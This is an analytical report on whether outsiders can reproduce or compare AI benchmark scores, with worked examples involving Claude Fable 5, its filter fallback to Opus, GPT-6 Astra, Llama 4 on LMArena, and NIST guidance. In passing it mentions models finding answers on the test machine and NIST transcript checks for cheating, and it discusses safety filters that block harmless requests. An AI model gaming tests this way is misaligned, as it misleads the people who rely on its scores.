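Accenture doesn't fit those criteria neatly. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic, under which it trains its consultants to use Claude and sells services based on the model. Accenture is large enough that it probably doesn't depend on this income, so it may satisfy the rule as Anthropic wrote it. But it would still have a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe. A stricter standard would exclude firms that sell the developer's products, or at least require them to publish what they earn from those sales.

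In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Financial auditors can check accounts against established rules, but AI evaluators have to make many judgments without them. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence so that more people can examine those judgments and develop better methods.

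That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's redactions. Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of training could help competitors or criminals. METR has the right to disclose which findings depend on redacted evidence, which is a useful minimum, but other researchers still don't get the evidence they would need to reach a different conclusion. Developers could partly address this by letting a second evaluator, with no ties to the first, examine the same private evidence and publish its own assessment.

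All of this access is voluntary. Anthropic says it signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge doesn't give METR a bank regulator's power to compel access. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could still complain publicly and test released models, but it would lose the access its November findings relied on.

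## Can outsiders reproduce a published score?

Anyone who can afford the API fees can usually run a public benchmark on a new model. Outsiders can check whether a published score is right by copying the developer's exact setup. Even an accurate score can be higher than any customer will get, so outsiders can also test how well the product works by running the model as customers receive it, with the usual safety filters, tools and limits.

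Exact reruns sometimes succeed. Harbor, which maintains the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort in the mini-SWE-agent harness and got 81%. Anthropic ran the same combination on its own computers and got 83%. If both testers made five attempts at each of the 89 tasks, chance alone could easily produce a two-point gap.

That comparison was possible because both testers had the tasks, the harness and the model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, was harder to test because another model did some of its work.

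### Claude Fable 5 and its substitute

Anthropic released the same underlying model as Mythos 5, for a small group of approved organisations, and as Fable 5, for general sale with extra filters. These filters are separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the development of advanced AI, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic was worried that people could use the model for cyberattacks or to design dangerous viruses. It made the filters strict so that it could release the model sooner, and accepted that they would block some harmless requests.

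When a request to Fable is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which is called fallback, and the user sees a notice. Through the API, a blocked request fails unless the customer has turned fallback on. Claude Code switches to Opus automatically. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Claude Code records the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so an evaluator who didn't search the logs could credit Fable with Opus's work.

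On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, both at high effort in the same harness. Filters stopped Fable 5 in 20.9% of its attempts, or about 93 of 445, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of each one.

Opus alone scored 82.7% on the whole benchmark. If the filters had interrupted attempts at random, and Opus had done as well as usual on them, the combined score would have been about 86.9%. The actual score was 2.6 points lower. The blocked tasks may have been unusually hard for Opus, or Opus may have had trouble continuing work that another model had started. The gap could also be chance, since the difference between two scores from 445 attempts each has a standard error of roughly two points.

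An outsider with an ordinary account can try to reproduce the 84.3%. Reproducing the 88.0% requires Anthropic's permission to use Mythos 5.

Even the lower score doesn't describe every customer's experience. Anthropic says the filters trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, so they interrupted Terminal-Bench far more often than they interrupt ordinary work. Someone who builds websites would rarely notice them. Fable 5 scored only 0.3 points below Mythos 5 on SWE-bench Pro and matched it on OSWorld-Verified. A biologist, however, would get answers from Opus 4.8 to most professional questions.

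### Scoring the model or the product

Outside evaluators had to decide what to do with blocked requests. They could let Opus answer, count each refusal as a failure, or look only at tasks that Fable had completed alone. The Batch's article describes four different decisions, shown here with Anthropic's own:

| Tester and benchmark | Treatment of blocked requests | Share affected | Fable 5's result |
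|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Opus finished the task | 20.9% of attempts | 84.3% |
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | Opus answered | About 8% of tasks | 64.9, first place |
| Vals AI, GPQA Diamond | Two scores published | Not given | 93.18% with Opus, 55.56% with refusals as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam | Separate and combined scores | About 35% of tasks | 22.8% alone, 22.0% combined |
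| ARC Prize, hidden tasks | No test | None | None |

The choice mattered most on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 ranked second on Vals AI's leaderboard with fallback on, but 94th when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The drop came from refusals rather than wrong answers. If Opus answered about 90% of the blocked questions correctly, the filters must have blocked around 40% of the test, and Fable 5 must have answered over 90% of the remaining questions correctly.

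The same change lowered the score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A broad average can therefore hide that a product is almost unusable in one field.

Agents' Last Exam tests models on long tasks with results that a grader can check. Its evaluators also compared models on only the tasks that Fable 5 completed without help. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. This is the best available method for judging Fable itself, because all three models faced the same tasks. But it doesn't measure performance in the fields that the filters removed, where the underlying model may be especially strong or weak.

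The published figures for that test are slightly inconsistent. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over. If Opus had taken over on 35% of the tasks, the combined score would have been 21.0%, whereas a combined score of 22.0% implies a share of about 15%. The evaluators may have counted refusals and completed handovers differently, but an outsider can't check this without a record of each task.

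ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 for a different reason. It requires developers not to keep its hidden tasks at all, but Anthropic keeps all requests to the model and their answers for 30 days. Anthropic does this to detect attacks spread over many requests, and promises not to train models on the data. By September, OpenAI's launch table listed Fable 5's scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, so somebody had tested the model on them.

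A buyer needs to know the score with fallback on, since the product runs that way, and the share of tasks that the filters affected. A researcher studying AI progress needs a score for the model alone. Vals AI and Agents' Last Exam rightly published more than one figure. A single blended score is acceptable only with a clear label, such as the "Default Fallback" that Artificial Analysis now adds to Fable 5.2's name.

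### Research settings and production settings

OpenAI notes below its tables for GPT-6 Astra that it tested its GPT models in its research environment or through the API. It warns that the output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's, which has different system prompts (standing instructions from the developer) and tools. A model name can also cover more than one version. The GPT-5.6 Sol in the table is the version in the API and Codex, while ChatGPT's ordinary chat service uses a slightly different one.

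These differences are probably small for most rows, but they are large for cybersecurity. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench without its production safeguards. The version on sale refuses to write working attacks, so a customer who reran the test would get a far lower score.

The same table lists 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 on ExploitGym, a score that OpenAI took from Mythos. When Anthropic ran its own cyber tests on Fable 5 with fallback off, its filters stopped the model from making any progress. Customers who ran ExploitGym on Fable 5.1 would probably be blocked in a similar way or, with fallback on, get the score of whichever Opus model replaced it.

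Astra's safety checks can also interrupt legitimate work, and in the API an interrupted task stops. An outsider's rerun could therefore record failures that have little to do with the model's ability. OpenAI's launch page gives no interruption rate for any benchmark. Anthropic's 20.9% figure made Fable 5 look worse, but figures of this kind let outsiders understand why their results differ from the published ones.

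Some published scores may well be accurate, but outsiders can't reproduce them because the developer used settings that it doesn't offer to customers. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can reproduce Mythos 5's 59.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools through the public API, because some answers take longer than the API's one-hour limit. The same is true of its results on the longest version of GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over long texts, because the problems exceed the API's limit of a million tokens.

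### Llama 4 on LMArena

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is the best-known case of a developer reporting a score for a version of a model that customers couldn't get. When Meta released Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, now called Arena.

Meta's announcement disclosed that the score belonged to the experimental version, not the one people could download. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons that people had voted on, in which the experimental version often gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. LMArena also said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

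Voters really had preferred the experimental version, so the score was not false. But it was almost useless to anyone choosing a model, because Meta hadn't released that version. Disclosing which version was tested is not enough. Outsiders also need access to it, or at least a score for the released model.

### Models that change or disappear

A developer can also change a model after launch. Two days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic changed the filter for requests about building advanced AI and revised the system card to match. An evaluator who tested the model on such tasks on launch day might have got a different result by repeating the test later that week.

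A product's score can also rise because its fallback model, which handles blocked requests, has improved, even if the main model hasn't changed. Anthropic's apps send blocked requests to the most recent Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 in June. By September, OpenAI was using Opus 5 as the fallback when it tested Fable 5.1 on a health benchmark.

Other changes happen without notice. A company that runs a model may store the model's numbers less precisely to save money (quantisation), reduce the amount of text it can read, or introduce a software fault. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) warns evaluators about all three changes and advises them to try a small sample first, compare the results with the developer's score, and investigate any large discrepancy.

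That advice is sensible, but following it could make outside results look more reassuring than they are. An evaluator who looks for mistakes only when their score differs from the developer's will correct errors that lower the score and miss errors that bring it close to the published one.

Access can also end completely. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the launch, and nobody outside the company could check their scores until it restored them. If a developer permanently retires a model, outsiders can never test it again unless its weights, the numbers that make up the model, are public.

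The model that grades the answers can also become unavailable. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to grade the Claude models' answers on that health benchmark, and Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade Humanity's Last Exam. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) calls the retirement of a grading model a significant practical problem. NFHA, a US fair housing group, ran into this problem when it tested language models for racial bias in recommending homes. It wants evaluators to plan for a replacement in advance.

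### Private tasks and large bills

Outsiders can't rerun a test if they don't have the tasks, which rules out OpenAI's internal tests and the full FrontierCode.

Cost is a further obstacle. Few universities will spend tens of thousands of dollars to confirm a number that somebody else has already published.

Rerunning only a sample of the tasks costs less. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and a model always solves 40% of them, never solves another 40%, and solves the rest half the time. One attempt at each of 50 randomly chosen tasks estimates the full score with a standard error of about 6.8 points. A sample this size would reveal a large error in the published score but not an exaggeration of three or four points.

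The same 50 attempts are much more useful if the developer has published a precise success rate for every task. The outsider can then compare results on exactly those 50 tasks, which removes the error that comes from happening to pick easy or hard ones. This roughly halves the standard error, to about 3.2 points, and publishing results by task takes a developer very little effort.

### What a rerun needs

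An outsider who wants to repeat a test needs at least the following:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Dated version of the model | The same name can cover several versions |
| Filters and fallback | Another model may have done part of the work |
| Complete prompts | An added instruction can change the result |
| Harness code, with its exact revision | The harness controls tools, memory and retries |
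| Effort level and sampling settings | They affect both the score and the cost |
| Limits on time, turns, tokens and memory | An attempt may fail only because it hits a limit |
| Grading rules and version of the grader | The same answer can earn different marks |
| Number of runs and result for each task | They show how much of a gap may be luck |
| Full records of the attempts | They show what the model actually did |

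Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 2.1 entry for Fable 5 covers much of this list. It names the harness and gives the effort level, the time and memory limits, and the share of attempts that fell back to Opus. It omits the harness's revision, the results for each task and the records. A competent outsider could get close to the same setup but would struggle to explain a different score.

Developers also need to report small changes to a benchmark's grading or prompts. For GraphWalks, Anthropic corrected a rule that gave no credit for a correct empty answer, and reworded an ambiguous prompt. Both changes seem reasonable, but someone who ran the original benchmark would get different scores and might attribute the difference to the model.

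Published scores for the same model can differ widely without explanation. In June, Agents' Last Exam reported a combined pass rate of 22.0% for Fable 5. In September, a table from OpenAI listed 48.7% for the same model on a benchmark of the same name. The later score may come from a different version of the benchmark, include credit for partial work, or reflect a better harness. OpenAI didn't footnote the score, so readers can't tell which.

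Benchmarks' own papers are often incomplete too. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scores twelve papers from 0 to 1 on five kinds of disclosure. Papers on agentic benchmarks averaged 0.38, and those on older kinds of benchmark averaged 0.66. None of the agentic papers reported costs, and none fully specified its harness, usually because the authors identified the test environment by a label that its owner can later attach to different software. The study is a small pilot with an untested scoring scheme, so the averages are rough, but changeable labels are an obstacle to reproducing scores that permanent identifiers would remove.

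*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) proposes a "pipeline card" for each separately scored task in a benchmark, rather than one for the whole benchmark, because the tasks may use different prompts, settings and ways of extracting the answer. The card would describe the procedure, and a separate record of each run would list the model, date and results.

### Checking the records instead

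Outsiders who have records of the original attempts can check part of a score without running the model. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) comes with 48 files that list whether each model answered each question correctly under 26 configurations. A reader can use them to recalculate every number in the paper in about ten seconds on an ordinary processor. This confirms the arithmetic, but only a new run can confirm that the models gave those answers.

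Fuller records let outsiders try different scoring rules. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, succeeds in 45 and loses 10 to computer crashes. Its score is 45% if the crashes count as failures and 50% if the tester leaves them out. *Rollout Cards* (2026) describes an experiment that applies several such rules to the same published records, then measures how much the scores change and whether the models' ranking does too. The experiment had to exclude papers that published only average scores.

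Records can also show that a reproducible score is misleading. If a model finds the answers on the test computer, it may do so again in every rerun and get the same high score. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation looks for this by having language models check full transcripts against a list of known ways to cheat.

Transcripts can also reveal harmful mistakes that final scores alone would not show. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that in records from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, the most common violation across all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

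### What NIST asks for

In January 2026, NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft that Princeton commented on, and took comments until 31 March. The draft's stated audience is technical staff at any organisation that tests AI systems, including developers. Following it is voluntary, and NIST acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

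Under NIST's draft best practices, evaluators should decide what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, and should document the test settings. The draft treats internet access as an especially important setting because a model may look up the answers (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). It also recommends reporting standard errors or confidence intervals and avoiding claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

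NIST's advice on sharing data is the most relevant to reproducibility. It asks evaluators to consider publishing results for each test item as well as averages. It lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, not a firm recommendation. The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat transcripts as a precondition for serious checks of an agent's safety. They also want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they run each task five times themselves.

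OpenAI's page for Astra falls well short of the draft. It doesn't include run counts, margins of error or results by task, and it doesn't link to transcripts of the benchmark runs. Anthropic's system cards also leave out most results by task.

In July, the International Network built on NIST's draft with guidance that asks evaluators to keep full logs of the model's work and the grader's decisions. They should also record the model version, the company serving it, the exact revision of the test code, all settings, and whether safeguards were on and why. These records would help a later investigation, but outsiders can't use them without access. The guidance mainly covers simpler tests and refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to agents.

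*What information should AI evaluators share?*, also from the AAIMES Network, says evaluators should at minimum disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. It recommends giving enough detail for others to repeat the test where feasible.

NIST is also working on standard documents for models and datasets. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) came out as a first draft in July, and the deadline for comments is 16 September (CADE, *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*). A common template could make missing details easier to notice if developers choose to use it.

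### What the law requires

The laws and codes on advanced AI are mostly about preventing serious harm and leave developers largely free to decide how to document a coding score.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring reproducible tests. The network notes that an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, along with internal and external validity. The chapter covers evaluations of large-scale risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign send their detailed reports to the EU's AI Office but don't have to publish what outsiders would need to rerun SWE-bench Pro.

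California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role outside evaluators played. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to have safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours.

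An Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first law in any US state to do so. Because the law concerns safety, the auditors will probably examine whether a company follows its own safety rules, and would have little reason to rerun its coding benchmarks.

A capability score can still fall under these rules if a developer uses it as evidence about risk. The clearest example is a test of whether a model can attack software, since the same result may appear in both a launch table and a risk assessment. For other scores, the main legal limit is the ordinary law against misleading advertising, which may punish a false claim but doesn't require a company to publish its prompts, harness or records.

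### Why developers withhold records

Developers have some good reasons to keep parts of a test private, and the AAIMES Network accepts three of them in its post. Tasks about weapons or cyberattacks may contain dangerous information, details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards could help criminals, and published test questions may end up in the training data of later models. The last reason also applies to transcripts, because a record of a successful attempt usually reveals both the question and a good answer.

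Competition is another reason not to publish complete transcripts. A rival can train a cheaper model on the output of a stronger one, which is known as distillation. Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts to do this with Claude, and it built one of Fable 5's filters to stop them. Thousands of complete transcripts from hard coding tasks would be useful to such a rival, especially if they included the model's private reasoning. Developers also have to protect the customers and companies whose code appears in some tests.

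Partial disclosure can deal with much of this. The AAIMES Network suggests giving sensitive material only to trusted organisations and publishing a description of how the evaluators built and checked the test. Developers can also edit what they release, as OpenAI did when it published an abridged version of Astra's reasoning alongside two new proofs about prime numbers. Benchmark owners could publish a few retired tasks with full transcripts and keep the rest hidden.

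None of these reasons justifies leaving out the model version, effort level, time limit, number of runs or fallback rate, because those details reveal no test questions and would barely help an attacker or a rival.

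## Can scores published by different developers be compared?

A score that outsiders can reproduce may still mislead beside a score from a different test. In the first days of September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. Marie (2026) pointed out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that, by the published results alone, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Marie doubted that ranking and complained that developers publish such scores with very little information about the harness, prompts, tools and sampling.

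The complaint is fair, but some comparisons are still useful. Readers can often work out where a rival's score came from, and sometimes how much a difference in method affects the score.

### Where a rival's score comes from

A developer that wants a rival's score for its launch table can copy the score the rival published, take one from a public leaderboard, or run the rival's model itself.

The rival's own figure is unlikely to be too low, because the rival knows how to get the best from its model and wants a good result. But the figure may depend on settings that nobody else in the row used, and it can go out of date. R&D World notes that Claude Opus 4.8's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 74.6% to 82.7% when Anthropic switched from the Terminus 2 harness to mini-SWE-agent. OpenAI had published 83.4% for GPT-5.5 in its own harness, Codex. The switch cut Opus 4.8's gap to GPT-5.5 from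 8.8 points to 0.7, although neither model changed.

The description published with a score can also be wrong. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Fable 5. The card had described a change to the grading of BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, but the runs behind the published scores didn't include that change. Anyone who had already adjusted for the change had therefore introduced an error.

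On a public leaderboard, one tester applies the same rules to every model and has less reason than a developer to favour any of them. The main drawbacks are that the newest models are usually missing on launch day and the tester may make only a few attempts per task.

How a benchmark's owner chooses tasks can also affect the ranking. The Terminal-Bench team calibrated the first version of Terminal-Bench-Science against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and rejected tasks that the strongest models already solved easily. This lowers those two models' scores relative to later models. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4%, a gap that probably exaggerates how much OpenAI's models had improved at scientific work.

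A developer that runs a rival's model can use the same prompts and grader for every model. OpenAI did this with the Claude models on HealthBench Professional, the test of how well models help clinicians. But the developer may run the rival's model badly without noticing. Models usually approach tasks in different ways, and Anthropic's experiments on computing resources showed that a memory limit can stop one method but not another. OpenAI also graded the Claude answers with its own GPT-5.4, which might give higher scores to answers in the style of an OpenAI model.

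Falling back to a weaker model when a question is blocked can also distort such a test. OpenAI measured 60.9% for Fable 5 and 58.1% for the newer Fable 5.1. When Anthropic's filters blocked a question for Fable 5.1, OpenAI let Opus 5 answer it, and Opus 5 alone scored 56.4%. OpenAI doesn't explain in the footnote what happened to blocked questions for Fable 5, so Opus 5's answers may account for Fable 5.1's lower score.

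Developers don't always explain which source they used for a score. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has 18.1% in OpenAI's September table and 19.6% in Anthropic's. Discrepancies therefore don't always favour the company publishing the scores.

### Terminal-Bench-Science in two launch tables

Anthropic and OpenAI published their September tables two days apart, and both included Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists 24.7% for Fable 5, while OpenAI lists 21.4%. The benchmark's own leaderboard explains most of the differences:

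| Model | Leaderboard | Anthropic's table | OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | Not listed | 64.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not listed | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.0% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.4% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.4% | 24.7% | 21.4% |

OpenAI evidently took the two older Claude scores from the leaderboard and the Fable 5.1 score from Anthropic. Anthropic retested its own older models and seems to have taken Sol's score from the leaderboard. Both companies therefore mixed sources within one row.

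The leaderboard's scores come from three attempts at each of 70 tasks, or 210 attempts per model. Fable 5 succeeded in 45 of them (21.4%), Sol in 47 (22.4%) and Opus 5 in 63 (30.0%). Anthropic made ten attempts per task with Fable 5.1. If it did the same with Fable 5, its 24.7% score for that model represents 173 successes in 700 attempts.

Anthropic describes its results for both older models as "within noise" of the leaderboard's and gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. That is too large for comparing the two sets of results, because it seems to include uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Both testers used the same 70 tasks, so only random variation between runs matters. That variation would be greatest if Fable 5 had the same chance of solving every task, and the difference between the two scores would then have a standard error of about 3.3 points. A standard error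 of 2.5 points is more realistic, because a model solves most of these tasks either nearly always or nearly never.

Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as Fable 5's 3.3 points about one time in five, so Anthropic's conclusion is right even by the stricter standard. Opus 5's gap is smaller, at one point. A slight difference in computers or software could have contributed to either gap, but the scores can be explained without one.

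The order of two models still depends on the source. Fable 5 is 2.3 points ahead of Sol in Anthropic's table and one point behind in OpenAI's, so a reader who saw only one table would get a ranking that the evidence doesn't support. The claim that Fable 5.1 more than doubled its predecessor's score is much safer, because it is true with either figure.

### Mismatches that developers disclose

Some differences in method are large enough that developers mention them in footnotes. In OpenAI's BenchCAD row, Astra scores 95.9%, Fable 5.1 scores 84.3% and Sol scores 83.3%. According to a footnote, the Claude scores "reflect 3 modifications to the eval", which Anthropic describes in its system card. The one-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Sol is therefore not reliable evidence of which is better. Astra's 11.6-point lead over Fable 5.1 is more likely to be real, because the modifications probably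 helped the Claude models. Developers usually modify a benchmark to stop it from rejecting correct work, which raises scores.

On OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, OpenAI rejected Anthropic's modified scores and used results that the OSWorld team had reproduced under official settings, which left Fable 5.1 with a dash instead of a score. OpenAI could defend both decisions, since an official alternative existed for at least one Claude model on OSWorld 2.0 and perhaps not on BenchCAD. But OpenAI kept a modified score on BenchCAD, where Astra led, and dropped one on OSWorld 2.0, where Astra would have appeared to trail Fable 5.1 by 72.6% to 77.9%.

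Anthropic left competitors' scores out of its OSWorld row. It says its results cannot be compared directly with older scores because it used OSWorld's August task files, which differ from earlier versions.

Opus 5 is in both tables, which allows a rough comparison. It scored 75.4% in Anthropic's test and 70.2% under the official settings on the offline tasks, a difference of 5.2 points. If Fable 5.1's score dropped by the same amount, it would be about 72.7%, almost exactly level with Astra's. Fable 5.1 may not respond to the changes in the same way as Opus 5, so this can't show whether it is better than Astra. But Fable 5.1's 5.3-point lead in the two companies' published numbers could come entirely from the difference in method.

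In Anthropic's November comparison, the FrontierCode 2.0 scores are from different effort levels: 49.1% for Fable 5.2 at xhigh and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium. They may still be comparable, because Cognition reports each model at its best level. Medium may have been Carbon's best, as it was for Fable 5.1 on the previous version of the benchmark. The comparison would be unfair if Carbon did better at a higher level that nobody reported. The difference in effort matters more for cost, since Carbon at medium may be much cheaper per task than Fable 5.2 at xhigh.

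Differences in task sets are harder to correct for. Anthropic discloses this problem for CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test. Suppose a test has 40 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. One model attempts all 60, solves 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, and scores 70%. A second model attempts only the easy tasks and scores 80%. The second model's score is 10 points higher, even though it did 10 points worse on the tasks both attempted. The averages alone aren't enough to correct this, so someone with the results for each task has to recalculate both scores on the shared tasks.

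### GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, eight days after Anthropic launched Fable 5.2. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI said Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI also said that Fable 5.2's leaderboard results exclude nine tasks on which a fallback model did some of the work.

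The effect of those nine tasks depends on the size of the test. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, which had 59.3% in September. If the benchmark hasn't changed since then, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 64.5% and Fable 5.2 about 59.0%. The table below shows how large Astra's lead would be if the leaderboard counted the nine tasks, first with full marks for Fable on all of them and then with zero:

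| Tasks in the test | Astra's lead if Fable got full marks | Astra's lead if Fable got zero |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −1.9 points | 16.1 points |
| 100 | 1.8 points | 10.8 points |
| 200 | 3.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 500 | 4.8 points | 6.6 points |

Including the nine excluded tasks could have put Fable ahead only if the test had fewer than about 67 tasks and Fable would have scored nearly perfectly on those nine.

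Results from another benchmark suggest that it wouldn't have. When Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, fallback models helped with 23 of 267 attempts. The score was 85.02% with those attempts included and 79.03% with all 23 counted as failures, so 16 of the 23 (70%) must have succeeded, compared with 86% of the attempts Fable 5.1 made alone. On Agents' Last Exam itself, Fable 5 also had a lower pass rate in June on tasks where Opus took over. The exclusion therefore probably made Fable 5.2 look slightly better, and OpenAI's claim about the score still holds.

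A 5.5-point lead may still be partly luck. On a test of 100 tasks, chance could explain a lead of that size unless the testers had compared the two models task by task.

Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, notes that Astra and Fable 5.2 have the same list prices, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Cached input costs twice as much for Astra ($0.40 against $0.20). The claimed difference in cost must therefore come from the number of tokens used. If the two models had a similar mix of input and output, Fable 5.2 must have used about twenty times as many tokens as Astra.

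That ratio is large but believable. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task at max effort and GPT-6 Astra cost $6.24. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than a third as much as GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam. If the same were true on the index, GPT-6.2 Astra would cost under $2.08 per task, which is less than 8% of Fable 5.2's cost.

However, the 5% figure applies to one setting of each model. On FrontierCode 2.0, for example, Fable 5.2 cost 15% as much per task at high effort as at max. If the leaderboard ran Fable at max effort, and lowering the effort saved as much on this test, Astra would cost about a third as much as Fable at high effort. Fable's score would change too, probably by much less than its cost. OpenAI's comparison supports the claim that Astra is considerably cheaper for this kind of work, but a customer who already runs Fable at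 moderate effort shouldn't expect to save 95%.

The lead also doesn't extend to every broad test. On the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Fable 5.2.

### When an index changes

Artificial Analysis replaces the benchmarks in its index as models improve, so a model's score can change even when the model hasn't. GPT-6 Astra at max effort is an example. Its September figures come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, and its November figures come from a later version of the firm's page on the model.

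| GPT-6 Astra at max effort | September (version 4.1.1) | November |
|---|---|---|
| Index score | 61 | 57 |
| Cost per task | $1.67 | $6.24 |
| Output tokens, whole index | 42 million | 54.3 million |

The price per token was the same on both dates, but the set of tests had changed. Version 4.1.1 included Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPQA Diamond, on which leading models score well above 90%. By November the firm was using harder tests such as FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0. Replacing one test can make a large difference. Fable 5, for example, scored about 40 points lower on Terminal-Bench 4.0 than on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

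The cost rose much more than the number of output tokens, probably because the new tests include long agentic tasks with far more input.

Comparing scores across the two versions leads to wrong conclusions about progress. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which puts the newer model at about 62, but this would look like a gain of only one point against GPT-6 Astra's September score. Anthropic would seem to have made no progress, because Fable 5.1 had 65.7 in OpenAI's September table and Fable 5.2 had 65 in November (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*).

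The error in cost is even larger. GPT-6 Astra's cost on the September index is 6% of Fable 5.2's cost on the November index. The correct figure is 24%, using the November index for both models.

Revising an index is worthwhile because tests that every model passes can't distinguish the best models. But readers need to compare scores from the same version. If a launch table doesn't name the version, the date the developer took the score is the next best guide.

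### A procedure for comparing two models

Readers can use the checks below to compare two models in a launch table. The example uses GPT-6 Astra's score of 64.6% and Fable 5.1's score of 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1.

| Check | What the example shows |
|---|---|
| Are the version and the tasks the same? | Yes, version 0.1, which has 70 tasks |
| Did the owner use either model to choose the tasks? | No, it used Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
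| Who ran each model? | Each developer ran its own |
| Are the harness and effort level known? | Not for Astra, whose score is its best at any level |
| Did another model do some of the work? | Probably for Fable 5.1 |
| Is the gap larger than luck would explain? | Yes, on these 70 tasks |
| Has one tester run both models? | Not in either launch table |

OpenAI doesn't report how many runs it made, but fewer than four full runs of 70 pass-or-fail tasks can't produce a score of 64.6%. If OpenAI made four runs and Anthropic made ten, random variation from run to run gives the difference between their scores a standard error of at most 3.4 points. The 12-point gap is about three and a half times that. If the scores are used to compare the models on scientific work in general, the choice of tasks adds uncertainty. The gap is then only about two standard errors, assuming each score has the standard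 error that Anthropic reports.

Known differences in method could explain much of Astra's 12-point lead over Fable 5.1. Choosing the best of five equally good effort levels could have added up to about three points to Astra's score. Anthropic's filters could also have lowered Fable's score, because Anthropic ran it with the filters on and let Opus 5 complete blocked biology tasks. Anthropic doesn't give a science score for Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0 Mythos scored 5.1 points higher than Fable. If the filters lowered Fable's science score by a similar amount, and the choice of effort level added the full three points to Astra's, the lead would be only about four points without these differences.

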